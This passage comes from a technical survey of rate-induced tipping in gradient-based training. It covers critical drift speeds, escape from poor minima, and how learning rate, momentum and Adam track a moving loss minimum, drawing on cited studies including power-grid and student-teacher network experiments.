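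The product $\alpha b$ is useless on its own when the inertia is very large. With $\alpha = 10$ and $b = 0.1$, it equals 1.0, as in the second run, but the landscape swings only 0.1 units to either side. The hilltop is one unit from the poor minimum, so it cannot pass under the parameter.

In the run with $\alpha = 0.3$ and $b = 5$, the leftward push first exceeds the steepest slope of the poor valley at about $t = 0.64\pi$. Ding and colleagues observed the jump to the neighbourhood of the better minimum around $t = 0.85\pi$, a delay of roughly two thirds of a time unit.

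### A steady slide and a single jump

Whether a single jump causes tipping depends only on its distance. A parameter at the poor minimum lands in the better valley only if the two-valley curve jumps more than 1 unit to the left. A steady slide below the critical speed can cover any distance without causing tipping.

One formula covers both cases, along with everything between them. Suppose that the landscape slides at a constant speed $v$ and then stops, and let $S(y)$ be the restoring slope. During the slide the gap grows at the rate $v - \eta S(y)$. Adding up the time this takes from the minimum to the boundary, and multiplying by $v$, gives the shortest slide that causes tipping:

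$$D(v) = \int_{\text{minimum}}^{\text{boundary}} \frac{v\, dy}{v - \eta S(y)}$$

For the poor valley, the distance a slide has to cover falls as its speed rises, from about 8.2 units at $0.65\eta$ to 4.1 at $0.7\eta$, 1.9 at $\eta$ and 1.3 at $2\eta$. An instantaneous jump has to cover 1 unit, the width of the wall. As the speed falls towards $0.631\eta$, the distance grows without limit. *An Application of Optimal Control Theory to R-Tipping* (2023) finds the same trade-off between speed and distance for a ramp of constant slope on the single sliding valley.

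Drift and jumps also have different remedies. Raising the learning rate tenfold raises the critical speed tenfold, so it can help a model keep up with a drifting minimum. It doesn't help gradient flow after a jump of 1.1 units, because the parameter is already in the wrong basin and the basins don't depend on the learning rate. A jump of that size becomes harmless if it is split into smaller jumps with time to recover between them.

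### Gradient descent in discrete steps

When training takes steps, $v$ becomes the distance that the minimum moves per update. If the landscape moves after each step,

$$y_{n+1} = y_n - \eta F'(y_n) - v$$

The parameter keeps the same position relative to the moving landscape when $\eta$ times the restoring slope equals $v$, the same condition as before. That position must also be stable, which requires the curvature there to be positive and less than $2/\eta$. In the poor valley the curvature is greatest at the floor, where it is 3. For learning rates below 1/3, no step between the floor and the hilltop can overshoot, and the critical speed is exactly $0.631\eta$ per update. At a learning rate of 0.3, the poor minimum can move about 0.19 units per update before gradient descent stops tracking it. With larger steps the parameter can overshoot, and a map that overshoots may have many critical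 rates, as *Fractals in rate-induced tipping* demonstrated.

For any number of parameters, Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping*, write the gap after one step as the sum of a restoring term, the drift of the stable state and a remainder. In gradient descent with curvature matrix $H$ at the minimum, this becomes

$$e_{n+1} = (I - \eta H)\,e_n - d_n + \text{remainder}$$

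where $e_n$ is the gap and $d_n$ is the movement of the minimum. Under a steady drift, the lag in each principal direction is the drift in that direction divided by $\eta$ times the curvature. The parameters therefore trail furthest in the flattest directions, and a direction with a thousandth of the curvature has a thousand times the lag for the same drift. Nathaniel and colleagues describe tipping as drift that the restoring term fails to offset. If the remainder is dropped, however, the equation describes a quadratic bowl, where a stable restoring term always offsets a steady drift in the end. Tipping comes from the remainder, because that is where the walls stop getting steeper.

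When time is discrete, a very fast ramp differs slightly from a jump. Kiers showed that as the rate goes to infinity, the system still takes one step under the conditions at the middle of the ramp before it meets the final ones. That step can decide whether the system tips. For example, with a learning rate of 0.3 and a total shift of 1.1 units to the left, a single jump leaves a parameter from the poor valley 0.1 units beyond the hilltop, and it descends into the better valley. If the parameter first takes one step on the landscape shifted halfway, it moves 0.18 units to the left and is still 0.08 units on the safe side of the hilltop after the second half of the shift. In this example, one update on one intermediate dataset is enough to prevent tipping.

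### How tipping can lead to a better minimum

At speeds between 0.631 and 2.113, the moving landscape dislodges a parameter from the poor minimum but not from the global one, so the parameter ends up in the global minimum whichever valley it starts in. On a stationary landscape, a parameter that starts in the poor minimum's valley would stay there.

This happens because the better valley has steeper walls, but a valley with a lower floor doesn't always have them. Stretching a valley to ten times its width without changing its depth makes its walls a tenth as steep, which reduces its critical speed to a tenth. The parameter can therefore escape from a deep, broad valley at a speed at which it would stay in a shallow, narrow one, although the landscape has to slide further before the parameter is out of the broad valley.

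Ding and colleagues prove two kinds of sufficient condition. The first concerns leaving. Over a time interval of length $\delta$, let $\epsilon$ be the top speed of the poor minimum, $\ell$ a limit on how fast its velocity changes, $E$ the greatest speed of gradient flow anywhere in its basin, and $R$ the largest distance from the minimum to any point of the basin. If

$$\epsilon > E + \ell\delta \quad\text{and}\quad R \le \tfrac{1}{2}\delta\,(\epsilon - E - \ell\delta)$$

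then every parameter in the basin leaves it at some time during the interval. The first inequality is a critical-speed condition, and the second requires the excess speed to last long enough to carry the whole basin past the parameter. The condition is far from necessary. Even the poor valley of their own example fails it, because its basin extends forever to the left, where the slopes have no upper limit.

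A parameter that leaves a poor basin may not reach a good one, so their other conditions concern where it ends up. In coordinates that move with the better minimum, that minimum's motion tilts the landscape. If, throughout a region containing both minima, the tilted landscape slopes towards a single low point near the better minimum, the parameter moves to that point. The tilt must last for a minimum time proportional to $\alpha$, because the parameter moves more slowly when $\alpha$ is larger. A second version of the condition requires this slope only in the landscape averaged over a short interval. If the tracking condition also holds for the better minimum, the parameter continues to track it.

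Escape requires enough inertia but tracking requires little, so Ding and colleagues propose starting with a large $\alpha$ and reducing it later. The learning rate therefore starts low and finishes high, whereas training on a fixed landscape usually ends with a low learning rate.

Ding and colleagues tried this on a smoothed version of the Ackley function, a test surface with one deep well surrounded by a lattice of dimples. They slid it back and forth by up to 24 units and kept the parameters on a curve that moved with it. With $\alpha = 0.2$, all 1,000 runs from random starting points jumped from dimple to dimple and were tracking the global minimum after two and a half cycles. The dimples kept their shapes throughout, so these escapes have the mathematical form of rate-induced tipping.

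### When the landscape also changes shape

The moving-frame argument requires the landscape to be stationary in some frame. A landscape that deforms as it moves has no such frame and no single critical speed. One can still freeze the landscape at each moment, calculate $\eta S_{\max}$, and compare it with the minimum's speed at that moment. This comparison is a reasonable guide if both quantities change slowly. Tipping is most likely when the walls slope gently while the minimum is moving fast.

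The guide fails when the boundary moves independently of the minimum, as the extinction threshold did in Yoshioka's population model. A rule based only on the speed of the minimum would have predicted no tipping there. In training, a neighbouring valley could similarly widen as the data change until it contains the parameters.

As a valley becomes shallower and its floor gets close to merging with the hilltop, its steepest restoring slope approaches zero, and so does its critical speed. Near that point, even a slow drift is enough to cause tipping, and an observer who sees only the parameters cannot easily distinguish this tipping from the bifurcation-induced kind.

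One test for tipping applies however the landscape changes shape. *On Conditions for Rate-induced Tipping in Multi-Dimensional Dynamical Systems* (2018) proves, for continuous-time systems, that tipping can occur if a stable state at one moment lies in the basin of a different stable state at a later moment. The paper applies this condition to the Lorenz equations, a three-variable model of convection. The proof constructs a timing for the path that makes the system tip, but it does not give a critical speed for training on the original schedule.

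These distinctions matter for the best-known practical case of escape through variation, which comes from power grids. Grid operators repeatedly solve the optimal power flow problem, which is to find the cheapest generator settings that meet demand within the network's limits. Mulvaney-Kemp, Fattahi and Lavaei (2021), in *Smoothing Property of Load Variation Promotes Finding Global Solutions*, studied a 39-node model grid that has 16 local minima at its initial demand. They solved the problem at 15-minute intervals over a day of Californian demand, starting each time from the previous solution and limiting each generator's change in output to 10% of its capacity. All 16 sequences of solutions merged with the cheapest one within nine hours. Ding and colleagues report that the gradient flow version also takes all 16 starting points to the global minimum.

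The landscape still had many local minima around the hour when the sequences merged. But most of the poor ones vanished soon after they appeared, and a minimum that vanishes does not meet the definition of a moving minimum.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Mulvaney-Kemp and colleagues replaced the Californian demand with sine waves that deviated from the initial demand by 5%, 10% or 12%. Of the 16 sequences, 12 reached the best solution at 5%, 13 at 10% and all 16 at 12%. In each case the number of distinct sequences fell until it equalled the smallest number of local minima found at any time. They suggest that the solver escapes at a time when the landscape has few poor minima, which would be closer to bifurcation-induced tipping. They also develop a mathematical explanation in which the variation makes the solver respond to a smoothed average of many landscapes. Neither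 explanation depends on a critical speed. The experiment also cannot separate the effects of distance and speed, because a sine wave with a larger amplitude moves both further and faster.

An earlier example is closer to machine learning. Fattahi, Josz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Absence of Spurious Local Trajectories in Time-varying Nonconvex Optimization*, reconstructed a small matrix from four measurements. With the measurements fixed, the problem has a global solution at $(1, 0)$ and a poor local one at $(0, 0.71)$. They varied the measurements so that the global solution moved around a circle of radius 0.2, and started gradient descent at the poor solution. Gradient descent gradually converged to the global solution, although poor minima still existed at later times. This shows that variation can let an optimiser escape a poor solution where it would stay stuck on fixed data. To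 attribute the escape to speed, we would also need to see the optimiser stay stuck when the same variation is slower.

### Deliberately varied losses in neural networks

If a moving landscape can free an optimiser from a poor minimum, one might move the landscape on purpose. In *Tilting the playing field*, Ruiz-García, Zhang and colleagues (2021) did this for neural network classifiers by giving each class a weight in the loss and raising and lowering the weights in turn, so that training emphasised one class after another. The amplitude $A$ is the peak weight of the emphasised class relative to the others, before normalisation, and the period $T$ is the number of training steps spent emphasising each class.

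On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, the cycling raised the validation accuracy of a small convolutional network called Myrtle5 from about 73% to 79%. It produced no statistically significant gain in a wide residual network, a larger standard design, though the experiments on that network were limited.

Their explanation involves a valley that narrows rather than slides. As the emphasis on a class recedes, the valley that the network occupies narrows. Once its curvature is too great for the learning rate, the steps overshoot and the parameters bounce from wall to wall, sometimes into a wider valley. *Dynamical loss functions shape landscape topography and improve learning* (Lavin and Ruiz-García, 2024) measured the curvature at which the bouncing began, for cross-entropy and two versions of squared error. It was close to the stability limit of $2/\eta$ at every learning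 rate tested. The stable state loses its stability there, so this is bifurcation-induced tipping, and slowing the cycle would not prevent it. Ruiz-García and colleagues also found that cycling moves networks towards wider valleys, whereas the critical-speed rule would favour narrower ones, because it makes valleys with gentle walls the easiest to leave.

A more recent version changes the data instead of the loss. In *Dynamical Batching*, Ratier-Werbin, Lozano and Ruiz-García (2026) varied the share of each class in the batches of examples used for each training step. In their main test, a network with 303 parameters had to separate three interleaved spiral arms of points. It reached 59.2% accuracy on new points with equal class shares and 95.1% with cycling shares. Doubling the training time with equal shares raised test accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, so the network was not merely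 learning slowly.

The benefit was much smaller for networks that could already fit their training data. A spiral network with ten times as many hidden units improved from 96.6% to 98.2%. On CIFAR-10, the best setting raised a narrow residual network's test accuracy from 79.84% to 81.27%. Ratier-Werbin and colleagues chose that setting by its test accuracy, so the gain is probably an overestimate. The network's training accuracy fell from 100% to about 95%, which suggests that the cycling reduced overfitting rather than freeing the network from a poor minimum. Myrtle5 had gained six points from the cycling loss but gained at most about half a point from the cycling batches, which is within the noise.

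Cycling the class weights may help small networks most because it moves some minima more than others. A network that classifies every training example correctly with near-zero loss is close to a minimum for every choice of weights, so cycling barely moves that minimum. A compromise that doesn't fully satisfy any class depends on a balance between the pulls of the classes, which any change in the weights upsets. Ding and colleagues note that training tracks a stationary minimum perfectly, whatever the inertia. Cycling might therefore dislodge networks from compromises without disturbing good solutions. Ratier-Werbin and colleagues propose a similar mechanism, but only as a hypothesis. They found that the pulls of the classes nearly cancelled under equal shares even in the large network that learned the task, so cancellation alone cannot explain why the small one got stuck.

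Their experiments do come close to testing speed, because changing $T$ while keeping $A$ fixed puts the class shares through the same sequence at a different rate. At large amplitudes, training collapsed when the period was short, on CIFAR-10 mostly to the level of guessing, but not when the period was longer at the same amplitude. The period needed to avoid collapse increased with the amplitude, as one would expect if the network could follow the changing emphasis only up to some speed. Ratier-Werbin and colleagues likewise suggest that the emphasis moved faster than the network could consolidate what it had learned.

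This meets one of the two requirements for rate-induced tipping, that the failure goes away when the same change happens more slowly. The other is that a minimum persists throughout the cycle while the network leaves its basin, and they did not follow any minimum through a cycle. The boundary of the collapse region also shifted with larger batches, although the schedule of class shares was the same. For now, the collapse only resembles rate-induced tipping. One way to start looking for such a minimum would be to save the parameters of a network that tracks a slow cycle and compare them with those of a collapsing network at the same points of a fast one.

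## Choosing a learning rate for drifting data

Raising the learning rate raises the critical speed in proportion, but gradient noise is a reason to stay below the highest rate that training can tolerate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each gradient from a few examples, and a high learning rate amplifies the errors in those estimates. The theorems on balancing lag against noise assume a single valley with no boundary to cross, so they apply to the lag that precedes rate-induced tipping, not to tipping itself.

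### Lag against noise

The balance depends on four quantities:

- the curvature $\mu$, the smallest curvature of the loss in any direction, so that the restoring slope at distance $e$ from the minimum is at least $\mu e$;
- the smoothness $L$, the largest curvature in any direction;
- the noise variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared length of the error in a gradient estimate;
- the drift per step $\Delta$, the distance that the minimum moves between updates.

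A bowl with one parameter shows where the trade-off comes from. Under steady drift, the lag is $\Delta/(\eta\mu)$, as before, so it shrinks as the learning rate $\eta$ rises. But noise scatters the parameter around this trailing position. Each update adds a random step of variance $\eta^2\sigma^2$, while the slope removes a fraction of roughly $2\eta\mu$ of the accumulated variance. The two effects balance at a variance of about $\eta\sigma^2/(2\mu)$, which grows with the learning rate.

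Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026), in *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization*, prove a bound of the same form for any number of parameters. Once the effect of the starting point has worn off, the average squared distance to the minimum is at most a constant multiple of

$$\mathcal{E}(\eta) = \frac{\sigma^2\eta}{\mu} + \frac{4\Delta^2}{\mu^2\eta^2}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best learning rate and the error at that rate:

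$$\eta^\star = \left(\frac{8\Delta^2}{\mu\sigma^2}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad \mathcal{E}(\eta^\star) = 3\left(\frac{\Delta\sigma^2}{\mu^2}\right)^{2/3}$$

For $\mu = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.01$, the best learning rate is about 0.093, which gives an error of about 0.139. Two thirds of that error comes from noise and one third from lag.

| Learning rate | Noise term | Drift term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
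| 0.01 | 0.010 | 4.000 | 4.010 |
| 0.03 | 0.030 | 0.444 | 0.474 |
| 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.046 | 0.139 |
| 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.004 | 0.304 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.002 | 0.502 |

Setting the learning rate too low increases the error far more than setting it too high, because the drift term grows with the square of $1/\eta$ while the noise term grows only in proportion to $\eta$.

In *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, Joshua Cutler, Dmitriy Drusvyatskiy and Zaid Harchaoui derived an earlier form of the bound without the factor of 4 in the drift term. Their best rate is $(2\Delta^2/(\mu\sigma^2))^{1/3}$, or about 0.058 in the example. Solving the one-parameter bowl exactly for a steady drift gives a best rate of 0.072, with an error of 0.057. The proofs determine the error only up to a constant factor, so the best rate's scaling is more trustworthy than its exact value. If the drift is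 eight times as fast, the best rate and the error are both four times as large.

The best learning rate also depends on the pattern of the drift. If the minimum takes steps of the same length in random directions, it often reverses direction, so a learner gains less by following it. In the one-parameter bowl with curvature 1, the best rate is then about $\Delta/\sigma$, which is 0.01 in the example, a seventh of the best rate for a steady drift. The bound covers both patterns because it allows for the worst one.

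### How steep directions limit the rate

The formula's rate is sometimes too high to use, because training diverges above $2/L$, the stability limit for the steepest direction of the bowl. The proofs cap the rate at $1/(2L)$ to leave a margin.

Suppose the example has one direction with a curvature of 100 and its flattest direction still has a curvature of 1. The learning rate is then capped at 0.005, and at that rate the error bound is about 16 instead of 0.139, with nearly all of the 16 due to drift. If the minimum drifts steadily along the flattest direction, the parameters trail it by 2 units, and no permitted learning rate can bring them much closer.

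According to Sahu and colleagues' formula, the cap determines the best learning rate when $\Delta/\sigma$ exceeds $\tfrac{1}{8}\sqrt{\mu/L^3}$. Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui call this the high drift-to-noise regime and consider it less interesting because the best rate is about as high as it would be without noise. For tipping, this regime is more worrying because the learner can no longer shorten its lag in the easiest way, by raising the learning rate.

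Larger batches may not help a learner whose data arrive in a stream. With $B$ examples per update, the noise variance falls to $\sigma^2/B$, but if the minimum drifts steadily as examples arrive, it moves $B$ times as far between updates. Putting both changes into the formulas multiplies the best rate by $B$ and leaves the error unchanged. Once the best rate reaches the cap, larger batches make tracking worse. In the example, with $L = 1$, this happens when batches contain more than five examples.

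### What momentum does to the lag

Most training adds momentum to SGD, so that each update carries over part of the previous one. In the heavy-ball version,

$$u_{t+1} = \beta u_t - \eta g_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + u_{t+1}$$

where $g_t$ is the estimated gradient and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how long old gradients keep their influence. A common value is 0.9. Nesterov momentum is similar but measures the gradient slightly ahead of the current parameters. When the landscape moves, old gradients point to where the minimum used to be.

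Sahu and colleagues conclude that momentum carries a tracking penalty that grows without bound as $\beta$ approaches 1. Up to constants, their bound on the steady error is

$$\frac{(2+\beta)^2\Delta^2}{\mu^2\eta^2} + \frac{\sigma^2\eta}{\mu(1-\beta)}, \qquad \text{provided that } \eta \le \frac{\mu(1-\beta)^2}{4L^2}$$

As $\beta$ rises at a fixed learning rate, only the noise term grows without limit, while the factor in the drift term increases from 4 to no more than 9. The lag grows without limit because the condition on $\eta$ lowers the maximum learning rate as $\beta$ rises. With $\mu = L = 1$, the maximum is 0.0025 at $\beta = 0.9$ and 0.000025 at $\beta = 0.99$. For a learner that always uses the maximum rate, the bound on the lag grows about a hundredfold between these two values of $\beta$.

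They also prove a lower bound that no tuning within a similar limit on the learning rate can beat. In the part of the proof about lag, the minimum of a one-parameter bowl jumps back and forth between two points. After each jump, heavy-ball momentum needs a number of updates proportional to $(1-\beta)/(\eta\mu)$ to halve its error. Under the limit on $\eta$, this is at least of the order of $(L/\mu)/(1-\beta)$, which Sahu and colleagues call the inertia window. If the jumps are about that many updates apart, the learner spends a constant share of its time far from the minimum. They describe the penalty as an information-theoretic barrier, but this part of the proof depends on the limited learning rate and would hold even if the learner knew the new loss at once. At a fixed learning rate, the window gets shorter as $\beta$ rises.

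A steadily drifting bowl shows how much that limit matters. To keep pace with the minimum, each update must have length $\Delta$. Momentum supplies $\beta\Delta$ of it, and the gradient supplies the rest. The lag is therefore $(1-\beta)\Delta/(\eta\mu)$, which is shorter than without momentum at the same $\eta$. Heavy-ball momentum behaves much like plain SGD with a learning rate of $\eta/(1-\beta)$, an equivalence that Sahu and colleagues cite from earlier work on small learning rates. On a bowl, heavy-ball momentum also remains stable up to a learning rate of $2(1+\beta)/L$. The much stricter condition comes from the proof, and Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that it can be conservative.

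They ignored the condition in their main experiments, which tracked the minimum of a round bowl in 100 dimensions for 5,000 updates, with the minimum moving 0.01 per update. The table lists their average squared errors at the lowest noise level, beside the lag and noise for heavy-ball momentum that the exact steady-drift solution predicts.

| $\eta$ | $\beta$ | Plain SGD, measured | Heavy ball, measured | Heavy ball, squared lag (calculated) | Heavy ball, noise (calculated) |
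|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.036 | 0.342 | 0.250 | 0.100 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 1.029 | 0.497 | 0.010 | 0.501 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.036 | 4.837 | 0.0001 | 5.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.528 | 1.054 | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.525 | 5.172 | 0.0001 | 5.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.545 | 54.250 | below 0.0001 | 51.3 |

The calculation closely matches the measurements. In it, almost all of the damage at high $\beta$ comes from noise, whereas Sahu and colleagues attribute the damage largely to inertia. They also explain momentum's two wins in the table by noise suppression, but in the calculation momentum raised the noise and won because it reduced the lag.

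They report that the minimum followed a random walk, but that doesn't fit the error of 1.04 for plain SGD at $\eta = 0.01$, which should have been about 0.06. In a second version with heavier-tailed drift, they measured 0.056, and plain SGD beat both kinds of momentum at every setting. So adding momentum without changing the learning rate can help when the minimum drifts steadily and the learning rate is too low, but otherwise it mostly adds noise.

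Their last experiment trained a student neural network to reproduce the labels that a teacher network of the same design gave to random inputs. Each network had 100 inputs, 128 hidden units and 13,057 parameters. The student began as an exact copy of the teacher, whose parameters then drifted by 0.02 per update. After 5,000 updates, the squared difference between the two networks' outputs averaged 28.31 with plain SGD and 30.19 with heavy-ball momentum. When the inputs varied a thousand times as much in some directions as in others, the averages were 1064.5 and 1275.3. Nesterov momentum did about as badly as heavy-ball momentum.

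Momentum increased the error by 7% in one case and 20% in the other. Sahu and colleagues used the same base learning rate for all the methods instead of tuning it for each, so momentum might close the gap with better tuning. The loss of such a network also has many minima, so we cannot tell from the output error alone whether the student was trailing the teacher's solution or had crossed into another basin.

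### Adam's two memories

Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square, plus a small constant $\epsilon$. *Adapt or Forget*, by Sahu, Hogan, Wells and Abir Sarkar, extends the tracking bounds to Adam. Averaging gradients over more steps reduces noise but adds error from stale gradients, while averaging their squares over more steps makes the scaling steadier but slower to adjust. Raising $\epsilon$ reduces the errors from both unsteady and slow scaling, which fits earlier reports that a larger $\epsilon$ stabilises Adam when tasks change.

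The bound explains the direction of these effects better than their size. Some of its terms grow as $1/\epsilon^4$, and it requires a learning rate below $\mu\epsilon^2/(4L^2)$. If $\mu = L = 1$ and $\epsilon$ is $10^{-8}$, Adam's usual default, that limit is $2.5 \times 10^{-17}$, far below any rate people use. The evidence for the practical claim comes from simulations of least squares, a teacher-student network, phase retrieval (recovering a signal from squared measurements) and matrix factorisation. Plain SGD did better than Adam when drift was fast and noise was low, and worse when drift was slow and noise was high.

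### Schedules that keep the rate up

Lowering the learning rate towards zero, as is usual on a fixed landscape, would make the parameters fall behind a drifting minimum. The step-decay schedule in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* therefore lowers it only towards the best constant rate, $\eta^\star$. The schedule starts at the cap, $1/(2L)$, where the parameters approach the minimum quickly, and moves the rate halfway towards $\eta^\star$ at each stage.

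With the example's values, $L = 1$ and a start 10 units from the minimum, Sahu and colleagues' version of the schedule has four stages. Their rates are 0.5, 0.296, 0.195 and 0.144, and they last 24, 10, 15 and 20 updates, for a total of 69. By the same formula, a constant rate of 0.093 would need 157 updates. The schedule saves time early on but ends with an error of the same order. It helps only if $\eta^\star$ is below the cap.

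Step decay assumes that the drift stays about the same. Fahrbach, Javanmard and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Rate Schedules in the Presence of Distribution Shift*, let it vary and found that the best rate typically rises when the data shift. They minimise *regret*, the total extra loss that a model incurs along the way compared with a model that always sits at the current minimum. For linear regression, they approximate SGD by a continuous random process and derive the schedule

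$$\eta_t = \min\left(\frac{vB}{(d+1)v + \sigma^2 d},\; \eta_{\max}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters, $B$ the batch size, $\sigma^2$ the noise in the labels, and $v$ a running estimate of the squared distance to the minimum. A shift increases $v$, which raises the learning rate. As the model catches up, $v$ shrinks and the rate falls again, because noise becomes the larger part of each gradient.

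They applied the schedule to three patterns of change. Without any shift, the learning rate stays at its maximum for a while and then falls in proportion to $1/t$. With a jump every 40 updates, it returns to the maximum at each jump and declines in between. With smooth drift, faster drift gives a higher rate. If the drift is constant and the batches are large, setting the change in $v$ to zero shows that the rate settles at $(4\Delta^2/s)^{1/3}$, where $s = \sigma^2 d/B$ is the gradient noise at the minimum. With $s = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.01$, the rate settles at 0.074, which is between the rates from the two tracking bounds.

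A path that looks unstable can still have low regret. In a two-parameter example, Fahrbach and colleagues moved the minimum along a spiral, one jump every 100 updates, and ran SGD at four learning rates from 0.003 to 0.1. The highest rate had the lowest regret, even though its path was the most erratic.

The schedule depends on how far the minimum moves, which is rarely known. Fahrbach and colleagues suggest estimating this distance with a running average of how far the model's parameters move. The estimate can be too high or too low. In the earlier example, noise alone moves the parameters by about 0.09 per update at the best rate, nine times the true drift, so the estimate would keep the rate too high. If the parameters fail to follow a fast minimum, they can move less than it does, and the estimate would then be too low when a high rate is most needed.

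They also trained a small network to classify pancreatic cells from the activity of ten genes. The data stream began with only one type of cell and changed abruptly three times, until that type made up a tenth of the data. With Adam, an initial learning rate of 0.01 gave the least regret, while 0.1 made training diverge. Resetting Adam's running averages at each change reduced the regret further, because it temporarily enlarged the steps.

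Fahrbach and colleagues also infer that networks without an increasing schedule got stuck in local minima, based on the slopes of the regret curves at an initial learning rate of 0.03. This resembles tipping but doesn't establish it, since they did not follow a minimum through the changes or repeat the same changes more gradually.

### Predicting where the minimum will go

If a learner adds an estimate of the drift to every update, only the unpredicted part of the drift causes lag. If the estimate is right to within 10%, the effective $\Delta$ is a tenth as large, and the best learning rate and the error bound both fall by a factor of 4.6. In the running example, the bound falls from 0.139 to 0.030.

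Predicting the movement of every parameter in a large network takes a lot of computation. In *Online Learning via Learned Latent Bayesian Tracking*, Gerson, Routtenberg and colleagues (2026) track only a few hundred numbers, which a second network expands into the full set of parameters. An extended Kalman filter estimates these numbers and the uncertainty in them. At each step, it predicts their next values, then corrects the prediction using a new labelled example. The correction is large if the prediction is uncertain and small if the example is noisy, so the filter effectively sets its own learning rate for each direction. The system, called AURA, learns the second network and the rule for predicting how the numbers change beforehand, from labelled sequences of drifting data.

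They tested it on images with gradually changing mixtures of corruption, such as noise or blur. At each of 1,000 time steps, the learner received a few labelled images. The table gives the classification error with 15 labelled images per step.

| Test set | No adaptation | Online gradient descent | AURA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST-C) | 47.93% | 4.53% | 1.63% |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10-C) | 41.81% | 22.37% | 14.28% |
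| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100-C) | 37.41% | 33.22% | 26.66% |

With only five labelled images per step, gradient descent did no better than an unadapted network on the 100-class set, at 37.93%, while AURA reached 29.47%. Gerson and colleagues also tested AURA on radio receivers that had to adapt to changing channels using six labelled signals per frame, where it made fewer errors than the alternatives.

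Prediction probably accounts for only part of this advantage. AURA's rule of motion multiplies each number by a fixed factor, so it can predict that a number will shrink or grow but doesn't track its velocity separately. Much of the gain may come from searching in only a few hundred well-chosen directions, which reduces noise, and from training on similar drift beforehand. A new kind of drift could move the best parameters outside the set that the second network can produce.

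### From lag to tipping

The tracking bounds assume the loss is a single convex bowl, which has no critical speed and no second basin. Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui keep this assumption when they extend their bounds to data that respond to the model, such as data from loan applicants who adapt to a bank's rules. In that setting, the learner tracks an *equilibrium point*, a set of parameters that is best for the data that result from using it.

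For non-convex losses, both Fahrbach and colleagues and *Adapt or Forget* measure the size of the gradient. This is a poor substitute for distance to the minimum being tracked, because parameters that have tipped into a worse valley and settled there also have a small gradient. Fahrbach and colleagues note that their measure does not distinguish local minima from global ones.

The two accounts can be combined, though this is an inference that none of these papers makes. A valley with a boundary looks like a bowl near its floor, so the tracking bounds roughly apply while the lag and the scatter from noise together are small compared with the distance to the boundary. In the one-parameter example, the typical distance from the minimum at a rate of 0.093 is about 0.25. A boundary 5 units away would hardly matter, but noise would often carry the parameters across one only 0.3 units away. To apply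 the bounds to a real valley, one would first have to show that the parameters stay inside it, which means ruling out tipping.

The learning rate that gives the smallest average error need not be the one that best prevents tipping. In the sliding valley $y - y^3/3$, the critical speed is $\eta$ per update, and below it the barrier in the moving frame has the height $\tfrac{4}{3}(1 - \Delta/\eta)^{3/2}$. For small steps and noise of constant strength, the chance of escape per update falls roughly exponentially with twice this height divided by $\eta\sigma^2$. A higher learning rate raises the barrier but also strengthens the random kicks. The ratio is greatest at

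$$\eta = 2.5\,\Delta$$

where the minimum moves at 40% of the critical speed.

The safest rate is proportional to the drift, whereas the rate that minimizes error grows only as $\Delta^{2/3}$. With $\Delta = 0.01$ and $\sigma^2 = 4$, the safest rate is 0.025, while the formula of Sahu and colleagues gives an error-minimizing rate of 0.046, using the curvature of 2 at this valley's floor. At the lower rate, the exponential factor in the chance of escape is about 11 times smaller, but the parameters trail further behind. When noise is the main danger, staying in the basin may therefore require a lower rate, and so more lag, than minimizing the tracking bounds would give.

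## A small network that stops specialising when its target drifts too fast

The tracking bounds assume that the loss has a single minimum, but even a network with two hidden units has a loss with more than one. Such a network is simple enough to analyse almost completely. Straat, Abadi and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift*, trained one on a drifting target and found a critical drift above which it can no longer maintain a good solution. They don't mention rate-induced tipping, but their result has the same mathematical form as tipping under steady drift, apart from differences due to the drift's randomness and the network's symmetry.

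### A student and a drifting teacher

The network in training, called the student, receives an input $\xi$ made of $N$ random numbers. Each hidden unit multiplies these numbers by its own $N$ weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function $g$. The output is

$$y = g(w_1\cdot\xi) + g(w_2\cdot\xi)$$

Straat and colleagues compared two choices of $g$, a sigmoidal function and a rectified linear unit (ReLU). The sigmoidal function is an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends, while the ReLU returns zero for a negative sum and the sum itself for a positive one.

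A second network of the same design, the teacher, supplies the correct outputs. Its weight vectors $B_1$ and $B_2$ have length 1 and are perpendicular. After every example, both turn slightly in a random direction. The student trains on each example once, taking a single gradient step with learning rate $\eta/N$.

The drift $\delta$ measures how quickly the teacher changes. With each example, the overlap between a teacher vector and its earlier value shrinks by a fraction $\delta/N$.

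The student has $2N$ weights, but seven numbers are enough to calculate its average error. Four of them, $R_{im} = w_i\cdot B_m$, measure how far student unit $i$ has aligned with teacher unit $m$. The other three, $Q_{ik} = w_i\cdot w_k$, give the squared lengths of the student's vectors and the overlap between them. When $N$ is large, chance fluctuations in these numbers average out, and they follow ordinary differential equations. If $\alpha$ is the number of examples divided by $N$, the first four obey

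$$\frac{dR_{im}}{d\alpha} = \eta F_{im} - \delta R_{im}$$

where $F_{im}$ is the average pull of the gradient and depends only on the seven overlaps. The equations for $Q_{ik}$ contain a similar pull and a noise term proportional to $\eta^2$, but no drift term. Random turns of the teacher therefore act as a steady loss of alignment, and they leave the length of the student's vectors unchanged.

At low learning rates the noise term is negligible, and only the relative drift $\tilde\delta = \delta/\eta$ matters. The critical values below refer to $\tilde\delta$.

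### The plateau and the way off it

The student starts with two nearly identical weight vectors that have no overlap with the teacher. Its error drops quickly and then stalls on a plateau, where all four $R_{im}$ are about equal. Both student units have learned the same blend of the two teacher units. To improve further, they have to *specialise*, each aligning with a different teacher unit.

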